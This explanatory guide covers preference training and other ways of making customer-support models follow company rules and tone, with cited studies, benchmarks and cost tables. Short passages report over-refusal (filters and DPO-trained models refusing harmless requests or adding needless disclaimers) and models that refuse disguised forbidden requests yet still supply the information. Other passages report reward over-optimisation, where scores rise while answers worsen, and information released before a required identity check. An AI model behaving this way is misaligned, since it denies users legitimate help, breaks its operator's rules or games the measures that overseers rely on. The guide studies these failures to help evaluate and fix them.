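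The rejected answers were also a weak choice. The original model was already polite, so training it against curt answers mostly discouraged a fault it didn't have. Its own lukewarm replies would have been better rejected answers.

The test was also narrow. The published script splits the list of questions without shuffling it, so 49 of the 50 test questions should be variations on one seed question about faster delivery. Almost all the training data covered other subjects, so the higher score suggests that the tone carried over to a new one. It doesn't show how the model would answer questions on other subjects, such as a lamp that arrived broken. For real use, OpenAI recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

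### Airbnb's support staff as judges

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support workers labelled replies during their normal work. For each customer message, the system suggested two replies in random order. The worker marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they would use it and why, and flagged irrelevant or missing documents. The workers labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day.

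Airbnb used the labels to train its reply model with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It also retrained the models that find and rank documents. The comparison included a version trained on labels that Airbnb had collected separately from live work:

| Measure | Original system | Trained on separate labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
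| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness, including company policy | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Support staff judged correctness. The helpfulness score combined judgments from GPT-4 and from a model trained on staff preferences, and each agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's reply 60% of the time and the original's 33% of the time. Staff adoption of the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

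The gains can't all be attributed to preference training, because Airbnb improved document retrieval at the same time. The original reply model had also already been trained with SFT and ORPO. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of fresh labels from knowledgeable staff than for the value of preference training in general.

A smaller experiment varied only the preference data. Training on replies that staff had marked as clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap rose to 0.137. Staff may prefer one reply to another and still be unwilling to send it. The shop could likewise ask its labellers whether they would send the chosen answer, and discard or edit the pair if they wouldn't.

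The benefit also depended on the model. With Airbnb's data, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for Llama 3.3 70B. An organisation that already uses a strong model may see a much smaller gain than the headline figures.

### Clicks as preferences at Meta

Customer behaviour can replace staff labels when there is enough of it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model trained for Meta's AI tool that suggests variations on advertisers' text.

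Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image and audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as chosen. They used the pairs to train a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The comparison model started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model but received only SFT on curated ad rewrites.

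Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of the two models for ten weeks in early 2024. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked its text more.

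The trial is unusually good evidence because it compared preference training with SFT in real use and measured what people did. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because AdLlama learned from click data that the SFT model never received.

AdLlama learned from Facebook users what attracts clicks across thousands of advertisers, but it didn't learn any one advertiser's voice. Jiang and colleagues list keeping to a requested tone as a remaining problem. They suggest that customer-support systems could learn from resolution rates or satisfaction scores in the same way. The shop would need to be careful with such measures, since a false promise about Friday's delivery might end a conversation as quickly as a true one and get a better rating.

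### From a written rule to training data

Achintalwar and colleagues say that training a model on the raw text of a policy may teach it the vocabulary but gives it too little signal to learn the rules. They instead had language models turn IBM's business conduct guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 separate rules, into about 76,000 usable examples of questions and tasks. They also wrote short scenarios in which an employee follows a rule, breaks it or leaves the matter unclear, and used models to produce more.

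For its courier rule, the shop could build preference pairs like this:

1. Write down what a reply must not contain and what it may contain. Here, it must not tell customers to contact the courier, but it may name the courier and give a tracking link.
2. Collect questions that tempt the model to break the rule, such as "My parcel says delivered, but it isn't here."
3. Sample the model's own answers and use those that break the rule as rejected answers. An editor removes the breach from each and adds what the shop will do, which produces the chosen answer.
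4. Add questions that only sound forbidden, such as "Which courier do you use?" Here the chosen answer names the courier, and the rejected one needlessly refuses.
5. Have someone who knows the rule check a sample of the pairs.

IBM's Granite tools automate part of this process. Each rule states what a reply may and cannot contain, and what type of reply to give, such as a refusal, a partial answer or a transfer to a person. One language model writes prompts meant to make an assistant break the rule, then writes compliant answers. A second model, Granite Guardian, keeps only the prompts that violate the rule and the answers that follow it.

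The resulting SFT data has one good answer per prompt. A team that wants preference pairs must add a second answer to each prompt that breaks the rule. The filter also removes harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, so a model trained on this data alone could learn to refuse too often.

Neither IBM project gives much evidence about the trained models. Baracaldo and colleagues say they successfully trained adapters, small sets of added weights, but publish no compliance scores. *Alignment Studio* proposes reinforcement learning but demonstrates only SFT, with a few example answers. In one example, an employee asks how to divide time between IBM and volunteer work on open-source software. The general model generates a warning against spending too much time on the volunteer work, while the trained model generates advice to consult IBM's guidelines on open-source participation. The trained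 model's answer is closer to the policy, but the employee may still want to know what the guidelines require.

The Granite tests were more informative about how people write rules. Five specialists, including legal experts and AI scientists, revised 102 draft policies, and a manager with real authority decided which to approve. They removed duplicates and regrouped the rest, leaving 80. In a separate test, three lawyers managed to write a new policy, but copied the files into Word to edit them.

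Some rules exist only in past decisions, such as how late a parcel must be before the shop refunds the postage. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) fits a regression to an organisation's past decisions to estimate how much weight the organisation gave each factor, then does the same for a language model's decisions. A score from −1 to 1 shows how closely the two sets of weights match. The organisation can then put its own weights in the model's prompt. Past decisions can reflect bad habits, so the shop should check that it wants to keep a pattern before teaching it to a model.

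### How well models follow company rules

Benchmarks mostly test models that receive company rules in a system prompt, the cheapest alternative to training. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for eight invented organisations and tests models on 5,920 questions. A car maker's assistant, for instance, was allowed to quote published crash ratings but not to discuss other manufacturers.

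Some questions were deliberately misleading. In one that sounds forbidden but is allowed, a user whose colleague has collapsed asks a healthcare assistant for the emergency unit's number and entrance. The assistant mustn't diagnose anyone, but it may give that information. Others were forbidden requests disguised as, for example, hypothetical cases. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

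| Method | Allowed | Allowed but sounds forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden but disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in system prompt | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Stronger instruction to refuse | 99.0 | 92.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Eight examples in prompt | 98.1 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Filter before the model | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |

With the rules in the system prompt, all seven main models handled nearly all the plainly allowed requests correctly, but only 13 to 40% of the plainly forbidden ones and 3 to 20% of the disguised forbidden ones. A filter stopped most forbidden requests but would also have blocked many people like the one with the collapsed colleague. According to the paper's text, the filter stopped more than 96% of both kinds of forbidden request, but the results table gives only 54 to 61% for the disguised ones.

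When the proprietary models failed on disguised requests, they usually refused and then gave the forbidden information anyway. The shop's labellers should therefore read the whole answer before marking a refusal as compliant.

A filter checks the request before the model answers. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) provides a benchmark from the technology industry for this narrower task.

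*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested 300 policies from 30 kinds of business and found that models followed them much less reliably when users kept pressing over several turns. Preference pairs from one-turn conversations don't cover that situation, and OpenAI's DPO service trains only on that kind. The shop should at least test how its model responds when a customer asks for the courier's phone number a third time.

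These benchmarks show a problem that preference training might help with, but they don't compare models before and after that training. Airbnb's correctness score, which combines policy compliance with factual accuracy, is closer to direct evidence. DPO can also make refusals less reliable, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### When rules conflict

A single customer message can involve several of a company's policies. Someone with a missing lamp, for example, may want a refund, the courier's phone number and an admission of fault. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots. Nearly half involved more than one policy, and the chatbots made errors about three times as often in those cases.

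The researchers then built a benchmark called COPAL, with 30 invented companies and 900 questions that each involved several rules. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1%. GPT-5.5 did best, at 15.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst, at 49.3%. Five of the models made errors only 2 to 4% of the time when given the same requirements one at a time. Most models struggled especially when they had to check something, such as a customer's identity, before giving information, and they often gave it too early.

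COPAL's low error rate on single rules seems to contradict *Compass*, but the two tests differed. COPAL used mostly newer models, its prompts spelled out responses such as withholding information or transferring the customer, and its single-rule questions included things the company allowed. *Compass* counted only refusals as correct answers to forbidden questions.

The researchers designed COPAL's questions to expose failures, so its 33.1% error rate isn't an estimate for ordinary customers either. In a smaller test, where a language model wrote questions from the list of policies without guidance on exposing failures, the error rate was only 4%. However, COPAL's automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found.

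COPAL defines a correct answer by attaching a "handling contract" to each question, which states what the reply must provide and what it must avoid. The LLM judge agreed with people 80.5% of the time when it had the contract, compared with only 56.5% when it had the company's full list of policies. Human labellers would probably benefit from a contract too. For the missing lamp, the shop could tell them that the reply must apologise and offer to investigate, but must not accept legal responsibility or send the customer to the courier.

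Sometimes one rule permits what another forbids. Training can't resolve the conflict, because labellers who follow different rules will produce contradictory preference pairs. IBM's Granite tools include a script that flags such conflicts for experts to review. Somebody with authority must then choose which rule takes priority, and the labels should always follow that choice.

*Alignment Studio* proposes a more flexible method for values that have to be balanced against each other. A developer trains a reward model for each value, decides how much each matters and uses reinforcement learning to raise the combined score. This could help balance warmth and brevity. It suits absolute rules less well, because a high score for warmth could outweigh a broken rule, so the shop should reject any answer that breaks a rule before it compares the rest.

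### When a rule changes

A trained rule is harder to replace than one in a system prompt, but training can shorten the prompt. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Amazon and the University of Illinois trained policies into models so that the prompt needed only an identifier for each policy. This made some prompts 97% shorter, which matters to companies whose policy prompts have grown to around 50,000 tokens.

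The researchers sorted rules into facts, required behaviour and conditions, then generated different training material for each. Facts became questions and paraphrases, for example, while complex conditions became worked scenarios. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B completed tasks under a complex policy, including when the prompt gave it new rules after training:

| Test | Policy in prompt | SFT on 30,000 examples | Training on policy material, then SFT |
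|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| New rules override part of it | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| New policy replaces it | 53% | 0% | 5% |

The trained models largely failed to follow the new rules even though the prompt stated them. Training worked much better for the older Qwen2.5-32B, which completed only 1% of tasks with the original policy in its prompt but 85% after both kinds of training. Training may therefore be worthwhile when a policy is stable and the model can't follow it from a prompt. The study didn't use preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether DPO would make rules equally hard to change.

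Suppose the shop signs a new delivery contract and wants customers to contact the courier about missed deliveries. Editing the system prompt may not be enough if the model has learned to avoid the subject. The shop would have to find every pair that depended on the old rule, relabel or delete it, write new pairs, retrain the model and repeat its tests. If it only added new pairs, the old and new labels would contradict each other.

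Good records make it much easier to update a model when the rules change. IBM gives each policy a version, which helped it track which definitions had produced which datasets, as an external audit of its model development required. Airbnb shortened its update cycle from three months to weeks, and found that mixing old labels with new ones worked better than using new labels alone. A company that mixes labels needs to remove old ones that reflect abandoned rules. Even with a cycle of a few weeks, the model's behaviour is out of date for a period after the rules change.

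A team can also train the model to obey whatever rules appear in its prompt. Choi and colleagues trained adapters on seven of their invented organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecom company whose rules were not in the training data. Correct responses to disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to 60–62%, with little loss on allowed questions. With such a model, the shop could change its courier rule in the prompt and rerun its tests without relabelling any pairs. It would still need another safeguard for the forbidden requests the model still mishandled.

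## When is preference training worth the cost?

Preference training is worth doing when a better prompt and better examples don't fix a fault, and people agree on which answers show it. Few teams should start with preference training. If the shop's answers are too long, a new line in the system prompt might fix them in an afternoon. Labelling 2,000 preference pairs would take two people more than 130 hours combined if each spent two minutes on every pair.

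### Four ways to fix a fault

A team can change the prompt, run SFT on better examples, train on preference pairs, or use reinforcement learning with a written rubric. In reinforcement learning with a rubric, the model writes answers, a grader (usually another language model) scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some models also have a verbosity setting, which adjusts answer length without a change to the prompt.

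| Remedy | Data needed | What it fixes best | How it fails | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or verbosity setting | Test questions only | Faults that a sentence can describe | The model ignores or misapplies some instructions | Rerun the tests when the model or a rule changes |
| SFT on better examples | A few hundred consistent answers | Format, voice and missing habits | The model copies flaws in the examples and may keep its old faults | Revise the examples and retrain |
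| Preference training | About 1,000 pairs or more, from labellers who agree | Faults that people recognise more easily than they can describe | The model overshoots or learns an unintended difference between the answers | Remove outdated pairs, sample new rejected answers and retrain |
| Reinforcement learning with a rubric | Prompts, a rubric and a grader that agrees with people | Requirements that a grader can score reliably | The model writes answers that score well but read badly | Maintain the grader as well as the model |

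In its tutorial, OpenAI advises against SFT for tasks where quality is subjective, against DPO for completely new tasks, and against reinforcement learning for tasks the model can't do at all at the start. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, grading also requires experts who agree on the ideal output. The shop could write a rubric for its courier rule, because its staff would agree on whether a reply sends the customer to the courier. They would agree less often on a score for warmth, and might find it easier to pick the warmer of two replies.

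Some faults need two of these remedies. OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO, so that DPO has to change the weights less and training is more stable. Google gives the same advice in *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. As Raschka points out, the SFT version also serves as a baseline, so the team can measure what the preference pairs added and damaged.

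### What DPO adds to SFT

DPO added little to SFT in two studies that compared them directly. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and three related methods on several versions of Mistral 7B. In one experiment, they gave the instruct version either more SFT, using conversations from a set of 200,000 that GPT-3.5 had written, or DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Test | More SFT | DPO |
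|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, scored from 0 to 10 by GPT-4) | 7.47 | 7.51 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.5 | 68.2 |

The conversation score hardly changed, and the maths score was lower with DPO, although the paper concludes that these methods improve maths. The large gain on TruthfulQA is doubtful. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the report on Tülu 2, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that UltraFeedback includes TruthfulQA prompts, so DPO may have trained the model on some of the test questions. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

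When Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the base model, its conversation score was lower than after SFT alone. Its MMLU score was higher, at 63.1, compared with 60.9 after SFT and 59.9 after SFT followed by DPO. A team that needs a good conversational assistant should keep the SFT stage but check whether the model loses some knowledge as a result.

The researchers also varied the amount of preference data. UltraFeedback has about 63,000 pairs, but after SFT all four methods scored best on conversation with 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers suggest that SFT had already produced most of the improvement. For the shop, this makes 1,000 or 2,000 pairs a sensible first batch. The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000, but they wanted to improve many abilities at once.

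In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (March 2026), Feng and Yang used a much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
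| DPO only | 89.46 |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. More data made a much larger difference in a separate SFT experiment, where accuracy rose from 78.7% with 2,830 examples to 88.7% with 283,000. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights is cheaper and more common, but it lowered SFT accuracy by about two points, and DPO recovered less than one of them.

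DPO has little chance to help on this task. If the right answer is "yes", the wrong one must be "no", so the pair contains no more information than the example alone. The shop's preference pairs would contain more, because a delivery question has many possible bad answers.

Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, a task closer to a question of style. SFT scored about 42 on a measure of how closely the new lines matched the originals. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65 pairs, each from a different prompt, but scores for repeated samples from the same SFT model varied by about as much. When the researchers made 325 pairs by adding more rejected answers to the same 65 prompts, the gain disappeared. The shop should therefore spend its labelling budget on new questions before it collects more bad answers to old ones.

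### Prompts against training for style

The evidence on style supports training more strongly than the benchmark scores do. Fine-tuning on an author's books produced writing that expert readers favoured, which prompting had not done, and Maiya and colleagues' trained personas lasted better than prompted ones. Neither experiment tested short customer replies, for which an ordinary prompt may be good enough.

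General advice on when to fine-tune conflicts. Mistral, a French AI developer, says one benefit of fine-tuning is that it "works significantly better than prompting". *When to fine tune and when not to*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that many teams now using fine-tuning could get good results from prompts, examples in the prompt or simple workflows. A team can find out whether prompting is enough for its own task by testing the best prompt it can write.

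### Side effects

Tülu 2 is an old model, but it shows how a successful round of DPO can damage an ability that nobody was trying to change. Its developers ran DPO on UltraFeedback, and these were the results for the two larger models:

| Test | 13B before | 13B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, not corrected for length | 78.9 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| Questions in several languages | 53.2 | 39.7 | 53.6 | 35.8 |
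| Average of seven tests | 61.5 | 61.6 | 73.8 | 72.1 |

The 13B model lost 13.5 points on the multilingual test while its average score stayed the same. Ivison and colleagues explain that most of the SFT and DPO data was in English, so DPO probably moved the models further from other languages. SFT had already lowered the 70B model's score from 62.6. DPO also made the models' answers longer, which may account for some of the fall after SFT, because the test measures overlap with a reference answer. Either way, a shop with customers in Spain should test answers in Spanish and include Spanish questions in its preference pairs.

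Safety can also decline. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO while its length-controlled win rate rose sharply, so a team that looked only at the win rate would have missed the decline.

When a customer trains a model on its service, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if it fails too often. These tests don't cover languages, maths or the shop's courier rule. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well.

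RLHF also risks over-optimising against the reward model, so that the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. To catch this, a team can save several versions during training, ask people to compare the versions' answers, and keep the version whose answers they prefer instead of the one with the highest reward.

DPO can also exaggerate patterns in its preference pairs. Raschka says the possible results include repetitive disclaimers and refusals of harmless requests. Some developers reduce the damage by mixing example answers into preference training.

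### Why OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service

OpenAI, which published the Good Vibes Corp tutorial in June 2025, began to withdraw the service behind it less than a year later. OpenAI's timeline has three steps:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning.
- On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
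- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting them from everyone else.

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a version trained on the last possible day would work for about a week. The hosted evaluation tool that the tutorial uses is due to close on 30 November 2026.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it saw fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. One developer on OpenAI's forum suspected a shortage of computing power instead, though both explanations could be true.

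Others make a broader case for prompts. Sawers quotes the consultant Rinat Abdullin, who says fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model the right context and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, sees a few specialist companies training models more than ever while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for that kind of work, so the article isn't neutral.

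*You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) adds that a better general model may arrive soon after a team finishes training. A team that relies on a prompt can switch to the new model and rerun its tests, but one that has trained its own has to choose settings and train again. Couch also warns that a model trained on real customer messages may reproduce them, while synthetic messages tend to be less varied.

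Teams still have some reason to train models as instruction following improves, since even GPT-5.5 made errors on COPAL's questions about company policies. But those errors involve rules that conflict or depend on each other, and training on preference pairs may not fix them.

### Who still trains models

Intercom, whose assistant Fin answers customer-support questions, gives the strongest reply from a company that trains its own models. Fin used Claude Sonnet 4.0 to answer customers from retrieved documents until Intercom trained its own model for that task. Intercom reports in Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* that none of the newer models it tested, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5, did the task better than Sonnet 4.0.

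Intercom then trained Fin Apex from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. According to company figures reported in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Fin Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, at about a fifth of the cost of using such models directly.

Couch is suspicious of small trained models that beat the best general ones, because a team can easily train a model to do well on its own narrow benchmark. Intercom's measure is harder to dismiss, since resolving issues is what its customers pay for. But the advantage is only two points, and the figures reflect the whole training recipe, so we can't tell how much preference training contributed.

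The cost saving is larger, but depends on volume. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on one summarisation task with a GPT model, and saved nearly all of it by switching to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that Fin resolves almost two million issues a week. That is more than 80 times the 100,000 questions a month we assumed for the shop.

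Open-weight models also let a company control its data and decide when to change models. Intercom trains and hosts its models in its own Amazon cloud infrastructure, and its *AI model training and fine tuning* describes how it first removes names and company details from the data. A company that has a copy of the weights can keep using the same model for years, which matters if it values consistent answers more than new abilities.

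Other vendors still offer managed training:

- Google offers preference tuning for Gemini. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- Microsoft (2026) expanded reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o4-mini in April and added GPT-4.1 models as graders. Its Foundry service also trains open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B.
- Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and reinforcement learning on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and customers own the result.
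- Amazon offered fine-tuning for Claude models when Sawers checked in May.

A managed service can still leave a customer without a replacement for a retired model. One customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's forum, because the model was due to shut down in June 2026 and they couldn't yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model.

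### A budget for 2,000 pairs

If the shop pays its labellers $30 an hour and two people each spend two minutes on every pair, labelling 2,000 pairs costs $4,000. Training adds little to that. Couch puts a small run at a few dollars and a larger one at a few hundred.

Shorter answers save output tokens. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a price-tracking page, listed GPT-5.4 at $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.4 mini at $4.50. New customers can't train models at OpenAI, so these prices stand in for those of similar models elsewhere. The short delivery answer uses about 55 fewer tokens than the long one. The table also includes a much wordier assistant, for which training saves 300 tokens per answer.

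| Price per million output tokens | Tokens saved per answer | Monthly saving at 100,000 answers | Time to recover $4,000 | Monthly answers needed to recover it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 55 | $25 | 13 years | 1,347,000 |
| $15 | 55 | $83 | 4 years | 404,000 |
| $4.50 | 300 | $135 | 2.5 years | 247,000 |
| $15 | 300 | $450 | 9 months | 74,000 |

The version of GPT-4.1 mini in OpenAI's tutorial dates from April 2025, and OpenAI will shut it down 21 months later. If the shop's trained model lasts as long and gives 100,000 answers a month, the shop will recover the cost only in the case shown in the last row. The shop could reuse some of its labels with the next model, but it would need new rejected answers to match that model's faults.

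Adding instructions to the prompt may also shorten answers, which would reduce the savings attributable to preference training. Thirty more tokens of instructions would cost $7.50 a month at GPT-5.4's input price of $2.50 per million tokens. If those instructions shorten the answers by 40 tokens, only the other 15 tokens saved count as a benefit of preference training.

Hosting can cost far more than labelling. Couch gives the example of a single H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs about $44,000 a year to rent even when nobody is using the model. If each of the shop's questions comes with 1,500 tokens of instructions and documents, using GPT-5.4 for all of them costs about $490 a month, while renting the chip costs about $3,700. Even if the shop's own model were just as good, it would need roughly 750,000 questions a month before renting became cheaper. The shop should look for a provider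 that charges for a trained model by the token, although Couch notes that Together AI tried this for small adapters and later stopped.

Token savings are therefore a weak reason for the shop to train, but better answers could be a stronger one if they send fewer questions to human workers. If each of those questions costs $5, the shop recovers its $4,000 by avoiding 800 of them. At 100,000 answers a month, that is about one in every 1,500 answers over a year. To test whether training has this effect, the shop would have to randomly assign customers to the old and new models and count how many still need a person.

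### Choosing a remedy

1. Measure the fault. Collect at least 300 real questions, keep them out of all prompt writing and training, and count how often the current answers fail. Decide now how much improvement would be enough and which losses would be unacceptable. A rule that allows almost no breaches needs a larger test, because a model that passes all 300 questions could still break the rule about 1% of the time.
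2. Check whether the model had the information it needed. If it invents delivery dates because it can't see the order, connect it to the order database.
3. Improve the prompt on a separate set of questions, try any verbosity setting, and include a recent model in the comparison. Run the held-out test once the prompt is ready, and stop if the answers are good enough.
4. If the fault remains, ask one good editor to write or revise a few hundred answers. Run SFT on them and repeat the test.
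5. If the fault still remains, give two labellers the same 100 pairs of answers. If they often disagree, rewrite the labelling rule. If they agree and an automatic grader reliably matches them, consider reinforcement learning with a rubric. If they agree but can't explain their choices well enough for a grader, use preference training.
6. Label 1,000 pairs and train on them before paying for more. Then add another 1,000, and stop when new pairs no longer improve the result.
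7. Compare the new model with the SFT version and with the best prompt. Test facts, languages, refusals, safety and length as well as the original fault. Don't rely on a narrow win, since a model that wins 55% of 200 comparisons may be no better than its rival.
8. Repeat the prompt-only test whenever a suitable new model appears, and retire the trained model if the prompt does as well.
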